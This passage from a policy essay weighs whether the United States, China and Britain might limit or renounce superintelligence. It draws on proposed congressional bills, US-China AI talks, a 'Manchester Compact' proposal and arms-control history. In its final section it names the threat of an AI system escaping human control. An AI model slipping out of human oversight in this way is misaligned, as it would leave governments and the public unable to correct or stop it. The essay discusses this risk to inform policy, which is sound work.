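Members of Congress have proposed going further. The newsletter Transformer reported that three major proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and that none had become law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

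None of the bills forbids superintelligence, but a determined president could come close to a ban by using the power to refuse approval or limit growth. A rule that covered only releases would still let a company build a dangerous system and keep it for its own use. The bills may matter more as pressure, because a president who expected a strict law might prefer to set the limits himself. Laird hoped to protect nerve gas by giving up germ weapons, and AI companies may similarly accept a ban on a distant superintelligence to protect the models they sell now, as long as the ban does not cover their next few products.

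### What Washington, Beijing and London have said

Xi Jinping and Trump can each gain status by leading in AI, but also by being the statesman who keeps it under control. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, lists these as the seventh of eight points. Xinhua calls the talks an "AI Dialogue", while the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

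The text commits the two countries to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but sets no limits. During the talks, Xi said AI must stay under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as the news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted. A week after the visit, he was turning down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

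Trump sounded more willing in November, when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account repeated the phrase about human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Such a rule would limit how armies use AI but not how capable it becomes.

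Optimistically, arms control often begins this way, with governments talking and agreeing on how to report accidents. Both presidents have now made public statements that a later agreement could build on. But "human control" is vague enough for each side to claim that its projects already meet it. When Nixon renounced germ weapons, his officials had written down which research could continue and which had to stop. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything comparable for superintelligence.

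On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The Biological Weapons Convention grew out of a British draft, which is a precedent for British influence. But Nixon was already giving up biological weapons for his own reasons, so the draft required little of him. The Manchester Compact does not call for any country to renounce superintelligence, and neither leading power has decided to do so on its own.

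### Destroying a weapon before someone else controls it

De Klerk destroyed South Africa's bombs at least partly because he was about to lose control of the state that owned them. No government has given a similar reason for holding back on AI, so any comparison is an inference.

Two plausible counterparts are the fear that the system itself would escape control and the fear that a small group of people would use it to take over. Katzke and Futerman warn that a company, a project leader or part of the security services could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. This could worry Chinese leaders as much as American ones, since a ruling party that tolerates no rival at home has good reason to distrust a system that might let one emerge. Unlike with most arguments for restraint, leaders could accept this one without putting humanity ahead of their own power.

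A president might also want to bind later presidents. Babbage argued that de Klerk used the NPT to do this, and a leader who trusted the present government with the technology but not the next one could use a treaty on superintelligence the same way.

But de Klerk knew that he would soon have to hand over power, and roughly who would take it. The leaders of the United States and China lack that certainty and can tell themselves that they will stay in charge, especially if their advisers expect to run the system. They would also be giving up a technology that might help them keep power, whereas South Africa's bombs were useless against protest at home.

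De Klerk also had the only bomb program in the country, and no nearby rival was building a bomb. Once he had dismantled the bombs, the ANC could not inherit them. If the leader of either the United States or China stopped superintelligence at home because it might escape control, the other country's system could still escape. Fear of losing control could therefore lead to a lasting renunciation only if leaders in both countries felt it at about the same time.
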